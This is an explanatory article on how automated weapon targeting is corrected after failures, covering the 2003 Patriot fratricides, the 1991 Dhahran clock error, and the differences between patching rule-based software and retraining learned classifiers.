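# Correcting weapon automation after failures: software patches and retrained models

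## What can be corrected when an automated weapon picks the wrong target?

An automated weapon uses software to help find, identify and fire at targets. Air defence systems have worked this way for decades. Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, tracks objects by radar, labels each one (as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, for example) and, depending on its settings, launches with or without a soldier's approval. A wrong label can lead to fratricide, the military term for firing on one's own or allied forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, as Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars*. After such a failure, the weapon's owner has to correct it and show the aircrews who fly within its range that the correction works.

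On one view, how hard it is to correct a targeting error depends on how engineers built the software. If they wrote its logic by hand, somebody can find the faulty line or number and patch it without changing the rest. But a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, has no faulty line to find. Engineers can only train the error away, and they cannot know beforehand what else the training will alter. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the proceedings of a symposium of the Upper Rhine region, makes the same argument bluntly about medical devices. Its example is an intensive-care monitor that turns out to make systematic errors once in use. The manufacturer could fix a bug in ordinary software, but with a learned model there may be no clear reason for the fault and no set way to find one, and manually changing the data or the model can easily have side effects.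 This argument is based on how the two kinds of software work, not on measurements.

### How the software arrives at a label

A rule-based classifier is software that labels a radar track or an image using conditions that engineers wrote. Under an invented but realistic rule, the software would label an object a hostile missile if the object is above a certain speed, within a certain altitude band, descending, heading straight for the battery, and not answering radio queries.

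In the radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, mentions five modes of IFF, including an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq (Mode 1) and an encrypted one (Mode 4). A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment can fail at either end. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power, and that the Patriot battery had never loaded the Mode 1 codes.

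Patriot's software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar emissions and so directly threatens air defence radars. The programmed criteria for that label were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in the board's account suggests that the computer departed from its instructions; the fault lay in the criteria people had chosen to write, which the board could identify.

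A learned classifier is software, here a neural network, that engineers fit to examples instead of writing explicit rules for how it labels things. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the procedure for military readers. The network receives an image as a long list of pixel values. Engineers choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect examples labelled with the right answers. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the function's answers are from the labels. Once the fit is good enough, the engineers usually freeze the weights and deploy the network.

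The trained network contains no condition about speed or silhouette. It tends to follow the real pattern closely where training examples are plentiful, but where they are sparse it still returns a label, possibly a confident one, with little to support it. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concludes that a human auditor cannot judge whether a network is safe by reading its parameters, which may number in the billions. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) therefore describes correction as retraining the network on additional data, often the test cases that exposed the fault, instead of editing source code.

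That part of the disputed claim is sound, but the National Academies committee found that the assurance practices that suit human-written software also apply to software with learned parts.

Learned target recognition is already in combat use. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, reports that in early 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can select and attack a target by itself after launch. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer in recovered examples, and variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. In other cases a person selects the target and the software only steers the last stretch, as when a Ukrainian drone lost its link in November 2025 and still struck a Russian tank. In a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, operators picked the general area and software picked the strike point, and three civilians died at a petrol station. There are no reliable counts of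 such systems, but McAuliffe cites reports that they remain a small percentage of the millions of drones deployed. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert sees AI target recognition in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units publicise. Outside the war, Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a 2026 demonstration of a drone running software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems. The drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as its top target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Scaleout named the network it used in a separate test in February as YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector that ran on a board hobbyists can buy. The war also supplies training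 data. Hale (2026), in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence intends to use 500,000 hours of drone video from the conflict.

### Five places for a correction

Labeling a target is only one step toward a launch. The weapon's owner can correct the classifier, the logic that turns a label into a firing recommendation, the operating mode, the rules of engagement and airspace procedures, or the crew's training. The classification criteria were one of eight contributory factors that the Ministry of Defence listed in the loss of the Tornado.

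Correcting the classifier means rewriting a condition or retraining a network. Better inputs can have a similar effect without changing either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises before, and wanted it fixed. A working transponder would have kept the classifier from labeling the Tornado a missile, even with the broad criteria still in place.

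Engineers can also change the logic that acts on the label. A mistaken label does no harm if it disappears before anything launches. The British board judged that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about one minute to decide. The board treated the missing delay as a matter of doctrine and training, but engineers could equally write it into the software by requiring a label to persist for a set number of seconds before the system recommends a shot. Against a real missile, that delay would leave less time to respond. This logic also depends on the classifier feeding it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reports particularly troublesome cases in which the code after a learned model relied on the model's outputs following a certain distribution, so engineers could not simply swap in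 a new version. Someone who retrains a targeting network may have to recheck every threshold downstream of it.

Patriot fires only with an operator's authorisation for each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war. He considers Patriot's algorithms too "brittle", or unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, for the more crowded air it works in. The obvious correction is to require crew approval, but this is only partly possible because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take each step. The Defense Science Board still thought the largely automatic protocol was poorly suited to a campaign with nine ballistic missile engagements and some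 41,000 coalition sorties. It asked for more operator control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

Rules of engagement are the orders that state when a crew may fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed theirs, which allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, but the British board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft. Commanders can change such orders without changing the software. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. Airspace procedures, which determine which aircraft pass in front of which launchers, can also be corrected. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, but these did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense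 Science Board recommended safe return corridors.

The last thing that can be corrected is crew training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them more on generic threats than on false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot fire had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to follow the wider air picture had atrophied. Training also determines how much the choice of operating mode matters. In Hawley's judgement, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

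The choice between a hand-written classifier and a trained one directly affects only the first of these places. If the Army replaced Patriot's criteria with a neural network, it could still add a delay, require crew approval, route aircraft elsewhere and retrain its soldiers. A drone without a radio is harder to correct because no crew can approve its strikes or send it orders after launch. Its owner can change only the network, the logic around it, or the limits that people set before launch, such as a map of where it may strike. The disputed claim therefore matters much more for such drones than for Patriot.

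### Three questions about any correction

A regression is a fault that an update introduces in something that worked before. Engineers have long worried about regressions in hand-written software, and the military tests for them. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, records that a user test of one Patriot software build began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with the completion of "Regression Test 2". Retrained networks can also regress. When an updated model wrongly labels a case that the old model labelled correctly, the error is called a negative flip.

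Anyone evaluating a correction needs to know whether the known error is gone, whether anything else got worse, and how certain either answer is. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions does little to answer the others, and much of the confusion about fixing weapons comes from treating them as one question.

Engineers also have to decide how broadly to define a known error. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example from self-driving cars in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. After a fatal crash into a parked fire truck with its lights on in 2023, no similar crashes came to public notice, so they infer that the developer had probably patched that scenario. In 2025, a car with the same driving system had a potentially fatal crash involving a parked school bus, also with its lights on. The patch may have corrected a failure to stop for fire trucks, but it had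 not corrected a broader failure to stop for public service vehicles parked in traffic near pedestrians. The same choice arises with the Tornado. An engineer could tighten the criteria until that one recorded track no longer counts as a missile, but the error worth removing is the misclassification of any friendly aircraft that has a dead transponder and happens to descend towards a battery.

Checking whether a fix has made anything else worse requires looking at cases that nobody complained about. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which deals with attacks on learned models, found it unclear how anyone would validate that a patched model performs as well as its predecessor. Changes to hand-written rules can also cause new failures, since tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles could let through a real one with an unusual flight path. Chang and colleagues argue that developers should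 repair whole groups of related failures at once, partly because frequent retraining creates more opportunities for regressions. But their proof that this takes fewer rounds assumes that no update makes a model forget what it could already do, and for a weapon that assumption most needs checking.

How sure one can be of a weapon depends heavily on how often it will have the chance to go wrong. The Defense Science Board estimated that with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq, there were millions of possible encounters between the system and friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Stadelmann and colleagues make a related point about a network that inspects objects in patches. If it is right on 95% of patches and an object has 30 of them, it will make at least one mistake on about 79% of objects. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are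 independent, but mistakes on successive video frames of the same lorry would not be. The 95% is itself an estimate. Developers measure accuracy on examples held back from training and assume that future cases will resemble them, but an enemy may repaint or cover vehicles to make them look different.

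## What was changed on Patriot after 2003, and did it work?

The Army and its allies made many changes to Patriot after its failures in 2003, some within days, but there is little public evidence that the software became better at telling friends from enemies. When soldiers tested the main corrected version in 2006, they still committed fratricides. This record gives little support to the common summary that the Army fixed the problem by changing the faulty logic, restricting the automatic mode and tightening the rules of engagement. An order that stopped Patriot batteries from firing without the Air Force's permission is the most plausible reason coalition pilots were protected for the rest of the 2003 campaign.

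### Two shootdowns with different causes

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot battery was isolated, which added to the problems of the broad missile criteria, the failed IFF, the missing Mode 1 codes and the Patriot crew's training to trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry board suspected that this was one reason the codes were missing. It also thought that a Patriot crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a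 working transponder.

Ground staff had tested only the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off, and some power failures in the IFF might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

The British board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured, and they may have started counting at different points. The difference matters for what could have been corrected, because a crew with a minute can call another unit or wait to see whether the track changes course, while a crew with ten seconds can do little except accept or refuse the computer's recommendation.

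After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley wrote in 2017 that commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by direct impact. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead. The F-18's pilot was killed.

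On this account, the software tracked a missile that did not exist, and the F-18 was hit because it was in the wrong place, not because the software misclassified it. (The Defense Science Board and Hawley's own 2007 review both describe the case more simply, as an aircraft classified as a ballistic missile.) Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the F-18, and neither would a working transponder if the radar was tracking something that was not there. The standby order had added a human decision before each launch, but the person making that decision did not know, or had forgotten, what his words would trigger. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, a judgment Hawley thought was made in hindsight.

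In another incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, without injuring anyone. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data on these incidents to determine their exact causes. Without that data, engineers cannot be sure that a correction fixes what went wrong.

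### Corrections on the public record

Most of the detailed evidence is classified. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its findings, and Hawley draws on Army inquiry reports that the public cannot read. DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal 2013 omits the details of one important test, which are in a classified assessment. The U.S. Army's December 2004 press statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, describes some of the changes to Patriot itself, but only in general terms. The table covers the main publicly documented corrections but leaves out later software releases.

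| Date | Correction | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Launchers on standby, software still in automatic mode | Order; in force when Patriot shot down the F-18 | Hawley |
| April 2003 | No firing without Air Force authorisation, even in self-defence | Order; similar limits still in force in 2017 | Hawley |
| 2003 | Manual operation; no batteries working on their own | Recommendation in an Army briefing | Government Executive |
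| May 2004 | IFF check with a controller after every take-off; cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure; closer coordination of airspace | Recommendations; work under way at publication | Ministry of Defence |
| December 2004 | Satellite radio at battalion level | Change the Army said it had made; number of units not public | U.S. Army |
| December 2004 | Software to identify, classify and correlate tracks better | Change the Army said it had made; contents not public | U.S. Army |
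| January 2005 | Repair of Mode 4 IFF, safe return corridors, more operator control | Recommendations; full report classified | Defense Science Board |
| 2006 | Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major software release | In test; request for conditional release followed | Hawley |
| 2006 | Fire Coordination Center, a larger team to control firing | Concept on trial in the PDB-6 test | Hawley |
| By 2017 | Extra oversight of firing decisions; training on incidents like those of 2003 | In use | Hawley |

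The British recommendations were sensible. A cockpit warning that IFF has failed lets the crew follow the procedure for flying without it, which makes them safer even if Patriot's software doesn't change. But the Ministry of Defence could not change American classification criteria. Its board sent its full report to the American investigators and asked British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did.

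It is unclear what the Americans did about those criteria. The British board wanted them narrowed to the known Iraqi threat, which would have been a very simple patch. The Army said in 2004 that its software now identified and classified airborne objects better, and that the lessons of Iraq had "already improved" Patriot's performance. It gave no figures and did not mention the anti-radiation missile criteria. The Army may well have narrowed them. People would most like to cite this correction as an example of a precise repair, but the Army has not made public what it changed or what effect the change had.

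The satellite radios addressed a weakness in the link between the battalion and the higher headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise engagements, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated by a poor connection to its own battalion. The Defense Science Board expected much of the remedy for isolated batteries to come from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a multinational successor with all-round radars and links to other air defence systems. It expected Patriot's transition to MEADS to be complete by about 2015. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, and American involvement in its development ended in 2013.

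### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called a lack of vigilance among Patriot operators and their absolute trust in automation. Vane commanded Fort Bliss, then the centre of the Army's air defence branch. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in Iraq had been fratricides. He wanted an explanation of how his branch had reached a point where they were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of the shootdowns. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train, in what became the Patriot Vigilance project.

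The team's explanation begins with the designers. In Hawley's view, the operators mostly did what the Army had taught them. Over about 25 years, the Army had gradually automated the operators' work and left them whatever the software could not handle. Nobody had worked out what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but its developers had not fully corrected this in later releases, and training did not cover it. The Army assumed, without testing this, that operators would catch the errors. It then trained them in fixed drills and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

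The team briefed Vane in October 2004. It recommended that the Army rework the automation and the chain of command so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and that it develop much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations at about the same time. If the diagnosis is right, a patch to the classification rules would have left most of the problem in place, because crews would have been just as ready to believe the system's next error.

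This case study of two accidents can't show how much each factor contributed. Tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same badly trained crew, but that fix depends on knowing beforehand which criterion will fail. The F-18 was lost ten days later through a different fault.

### The PDB-6 test

PDB-6 was the Army's main software response to Iraq. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, described it as a mix of improvements requested by users, upgrades already planned and lessons from the war. The Army gave it to a unit of soldiers for a Limited User Test, and Hawley's group evaluated the human side.

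The test was also meant to try out the Fire Coordination Center. In 2003 the decision to fire rested largely with two people in a battery's control van and a small team at battalion level. The new centre would be in the battalion command post and work like a warship's combat information centre, with more people building a picture of the airspace. If it succeeded, it would take over the firing decision. Hawley thought this could be a large step forward, provided that the extra people made decisions more accurate without making them too slow.

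DOT&E's *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* for fiscal 2006 describes the tests. In August and September 2006, the Army ran the software at Fort Bliss on a simulator connected to real Patriot equipment. In September, it also tested Patriot's links with other systems in Colorado. Sustained field operations followed in November, and crews fired live missiles at three targets during the autumn. In early 2007, the Army ran regression tests on the simulator.

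From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched the unit prepare for the test. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. The training paid too little attention to the air battle, which was the subject of the test. Standards were too low, the teaching methods were unsuitable, and soldiers got poor feedback on their mistakes. The team had already described these problems in its reports on the 2003 shootdowns.

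Hawley writes that during the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". These conditions included lost network connections, dropped tracks, and tracks that the system wrongly matched with one another. Many of the human errors of 2003 reappeared, with similar results.

This is the most important public evidence about whether the corrections worked, but it is incomplete. Hawley doesn't give the number of fratricides or engagements, so nobody can compare the test with the 18% of 2003. He also counts the fratricides together with the conditions that produce them. Because the crews were poorly trained, the test could not separate faults in the software from faults in its use. Hawley himself says PDB-6 might have performed well with expert crews. He adds that testers often rewrote or restricted events to suit what the soldiers could do, which would tend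 to make a test easier than a war. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls an exercise of this kind a "hollow test" because it satisfies the requirement to hold a test but teaches little about the system.

Hawley's team had been arguing for better training for two years, so he was not a neutral observer. But the Army's own evaluation centre also found that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* for fiscal 2007 reports the same finding and adds that the new software increased some operators' workload. DOT&E does not mention fratricides in its public pages on the test, so Hawley's account is the only public source for them.

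DOT&E found that Patriot exchanged information with other air and missile defence systems markedly better than in the last such demonstration in 2002, although some problems remained. This is decent evidence that work on communications had helped. In live firings, Patriot also hit two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target. These hits show that Patriot can intercept hostile targets, but not whether it will hold fire when a friendly aircraft looks hostile.

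Patriot's performance against cruise missiles and aircraft was mixed. DOT&E could not judge its performance against anti-radiation missiles because it lacked data on how well the interceptors destroy them. The Army had planned a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile target and bought a suitable one through the Navy, but a higher-priority project took it. The missing data left a large gap in the evaluation, because narrower criteria for identifying these missiles might let a real one through.

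The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time, although the F-18 was lost because a battalion headquarters and its batteries misunderstood each other. DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF, which had failed in the Tornado. The Army had still not done so in 2010.

After the test, the Army prepared a request for a conditional release, which would put PDB-6 into service with fixes promised for later. Hawley reports enormous pressure on his team to support it. He writes that the request contained the usual assurances about the system and mostly left out the human errors and training failures. He does not record the decision, but he explains why such failures are easy to pass over. When a test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must submit a plan to fix it, and an evaluator monitors progress. Other commands are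 responsible for training, and the evaluator had no authority to demand a plan from them. A correction that depended on both new software and better crews could therefore go ahead with only the software work being monitored.

Hawley concluded that Patriot with the PDB-6 software had become too complex for its operators to use effectively unless their training changed. He did see some progress, as a new method of unit training had been demonstrated for the first time and the Army was revising how it prepared soldiers for tests of later releases.

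### Later releases

The Army kept updating the software, but tests still found the same kinds of problems. DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* for fiscal 2009 covers ground tests of the next release, PDB-6.5, in late 2008. Patriot met most of its objectives, but in some incidents it misclassified targets, fired at targets it should have left alone, or failed to fire at targets it should have engaged. Misclassification was therefore still a problem five years after the war. However, these were developmental tests, meant to find faults before soldiers take over, so the errors do not show how the finished release would perform.

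The Army also could not test Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, because the Federal Aviation Administration worried about some of the signals its interrogators could transmit. In May 2009 the Army tried out crew procedures for PDB-6.5, a software release that evidently changed the crew's job. Of 102 critical tasks, the Army confirmed 19 as they stood, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the remaining 18.

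When soldiers tested PDB-6.5 in 2009 and 2010, the Army had a second simulator and could for the first time give a battalion the combined air picture of two batteries. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* for fiscal 2010 reports that performance improved against some types of threat and worsened against others. It also found that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. The test of PDB-7 in 2012 and early 2013 had the same mixed results. DOT&E judged training inadequate, as it had for PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. The Army had made this problem worse by moving many experienced operators out of the test unit beforehand.

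Two successive updates to Patriot's largely hand-written software each made the system better at some things and worse at others. DOT&E keeps the details classified, at least for PDB-7, and a loss against a threat may mean that Patriot missed more enemy missiles, with no added danger to friendly aircraft. The public can't tell how much of the loss came from the code in either case. For PDB-7, DOT&E blames at least part of the loss on engagement procedures that the Army had not examined thoroughly enough before the test.

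The regression in PDB-8 was clearly in the software. The release was meant to improve combat identification and Mode 5 IFF and to reduce false tracks, aims that seem to match what went wrong in 2003. DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal 2016 reports that, in developmental tests in 2015 and 2016, PDB-8 sent too many IFF queries and handled IFF worse than PDB-7 had. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive described in 2003, so many queries had reached aircraft transponders in earlier exercises that the transponders jammed. An update intended to improve identification had thus brought back a known cause of identification failure. The Army patched the software and planned to verify the patch in an operational test that ran into 2017. The testing process worked as it should, since it caught the regression before the release reached the field.

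Two gaps in the testing lasted more than a decade. In fiscal 2005, DOT&E recommended that the Army test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions that had proved dangerous in Iraq, and it was still recommending this in 2016. By then, the flight test against an anti-radiation missile, which the Army had scheduled for December 2007, had slipped to 2021, again for lack of a target.

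### The years without another shootdown

Hawley credits the Army with several changes by 2017. He thinks the most important was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army had also added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors taught trainees to question the computer's classification, using incidents like those of 2003 as examples. But the courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met something they had not trained for.

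That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Army fixed Patriot. Supporters of the claim can point out that no third American Patriot fratricide occurred after April 2003, but this is weak evidence about the software. After the Air Force took over the firing decision, Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came. If the software had kept mislabelling friendly aircraft in those weeks, nobody would have died as a result, and the public could not have found out.

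The same applies to later years, as long as similar restrictions remain. A battery that needs outside permission can make a bad recommendation without any visible consequence. Patriot has also rarely operated since 2003 in conditions like that year's, when dozens of batteries were deployed beneath tens of thousands of friendly flights in a month. Years of guarding a base with little air traffic provide almost no evidence of how a battery would behave in crowded air.

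Ukrainian member of parliament Mariana Bezuhla claimed that a Patriot had shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024, which the air force did not confirm at the time. In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait during the fighting in the Gulf. A Kuwaiti F-18 reportedly hit them, so these losses should not be attributed to Patriot.

Of the three remedies usually cited, the change in rules has the best claim to have worked, and it did so by taking the decision to fire away from the battery. Restricting the launchers while leaving the software in automatic mode failed within days. Changes to the classification logic may have helped, but the Army has published no evidence that they did, and errors of the same general kind kept appearing in its tests.

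The rule also makes it harder to stop ballistic missiles, which Hawley points out often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask the Air Force first. Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq had fired few missiles and fired no more after the order. Against an enemy who fired dozens at once, commanders would have to choose between accepting hits and letting batteries fire without asking. If they let batteries fire, the quality of the software and the crews would matter as much as it did in 2003.

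## How narrow is a patch to hand-written weapon software?

A patch to hand-written software can be very narrow. The engineer knows which lines changed and can sometimes work out exactly which radar tracks will get a different label. But the engineer also has to know what else depends on those lines, and in large programs that knowledge is often incomplete. In one well-known study of operating systems, between one in seven and one in four fixes to released software were wrong. Engineers can therefore patch a simple rule without affecting anything else, but they can't count on doing so in a system as large as Patriot.

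### Tracing the effects of a change

Before releasing a patch, engineers can do a change-impact analysis to find which parts of the program it could affect. They start at the changed line and find all the code that reads the value it produces. They then find the code that reads the output of that code, and repeat until they find no more. Any code they have not reached should behave as it did before.

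Engineers can check the analysis by rerunning old tests. A test that runs only code they judged unaffected should give the same result as before the patch, so a different result suggests that they missed a dependency. Tests that run the patched code need more thought, because some of their results should change.

A patch to hand-written software can have a precisely defined effect. In a hypothetical example, a rule labels a track a missile if its speed is above 200 metres per second. After the rule mislabels a friendly jet, engineers raise the threshold to 300. The label changes only for tracks with speeds above 200 and up to 300 metres per second. Slower tracks are still not labelled missiles, and faster tracks still are.

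Engineers can then search an archive of recorded tracks for speeds in that range. Suppose they find 480 friendly aircraft and 20 cruise missiles. The patch would have spared the 480 aircraft and missed the 20 missiles. If the rule also requires the object to be descending towards the battery, the patch changes the classification of even fewer tracks, because a level track in that speed range never counted as a missile. Engineers don't have to retest the other speeds.

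The speed range is exact, but the counts depend on the archive, which cannot show how many missiles a future enemy will fly at 250 metres per second. The range also applies to a single speed reading, while a track contains a series of them. A missile that accelerates from 150 to 600 metres per second still gets the right label, but later than before, which leaves the crew less time. The rules for aircraft then apply to any object that no longer counts as a missile, and one of them may still label it hostile.

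Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles may have allowed a correction almost this simple. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), put the Tornado's speed at about Mach 0.8 and the speed of the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre at Mach 2.

Real patches often do more than change a number. *Tracking Code Bug Fix Ripple Effect* gives the example of log4j, a widely used component that records what a program does. Its developers fixed known security flaws by adding and removing whole blocks of code, which exposed further security problems. The effect of such a change can't be described by a single range of inputs.

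### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), traced the failure to a rounding error.

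When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time to predict where it would next appear. The radar then processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds by multiplying by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers held a value slightly below 0.1. GAO reported a total error of 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. That is about 0.000000095 seconds for each of the 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, the same error as cutting off the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places.

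GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which still puts the missile far outside the gate. According to the Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, the system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

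GAO's explanation does not fully account for how far the gate moved. To predict the missile's next position, the computer needs the time since the radar last detected it, which is the difference between two clock readings. If the computer had converted both readings with the same slightly low value for a tenth of a second, the errors would almost have cancelled. Over one second, the remaining error would have moved the gate by about two millimetres.

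Later in 1992, the numerical analyst Robert Skeel wrote in *SIAM News* that programmers had already added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted Patriot to ballistic missiles, but had not put it everywhere it was needed. As a result, he explained, the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. Something must have stopped the errors from cancelling, and an incomplete patch would explain it well. But GAO does not mention such a patch, although its investigators examined the relevant assembly code, so Skeel's account is plausible but unconfirmed. If he was right, a change-impact analysis that traced the clock value to every place that used it would have found the missing conversions.

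The final correction was about as narrow as a patch to a weapon can be. Engineers knew the cause of the error, could calculate its size for any running time, and changed the software to compensate for it. GAO checked the result by doing the key calculations itself. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. The test was sensible because a battery that no longer needs frequent restarts may run long enough for faults to appear that restarting used to prevent.

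The patch reached Dhahran a day too late to help the soldiers there. On 11 February, the Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. (American commanders had decided not to use data recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.) The Project Office released the corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't arrive until 26 February because wartime transport took time to arrange. Each software change also required shutting down a battery for at least one to two hours.

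Restarting the system was a much quicker remedy. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February, the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Army officials assumed nobody would run a battery for that long, and they had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit. Simple proportion would have given them about 20 hours.

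### How often patches are wrong

Several parts of the program used the clock reading. Small patches often have effects elsewhere because of shared values like this. In the invented example, another programmer might have reused the 200 metres per second threshold to decide how often the radar checks an object. Raising it to 300 would then make the radar check some objects less often, although the engineers only meant to change a label. Change-impact analysis can find this dependency if both pieces of code refer to the same variable. If the other programmer typed the number 200 separately, the patch won't affect the radar, but the two parts of the program will then use different speeds to define a fast object.

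A patch's effects on timing are harder to trace. A weapon's computer has to finish its calculations before the next radar signals arrive, so a patch that gives the right answer too slowly can delay other tasks. Some faults, called concurrency bugs, appear only when tasks running at the same time interact in a particular order, so the same test can pass a hundred times and then fail.

The number of possible combinations of settings also grows too quickly for testers to try them all. Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Settings that each work as their designers intended can be dangerous in combination. In 2003, for example, Patriot shot down the F-18 after an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready while the software was still in automatic mode.

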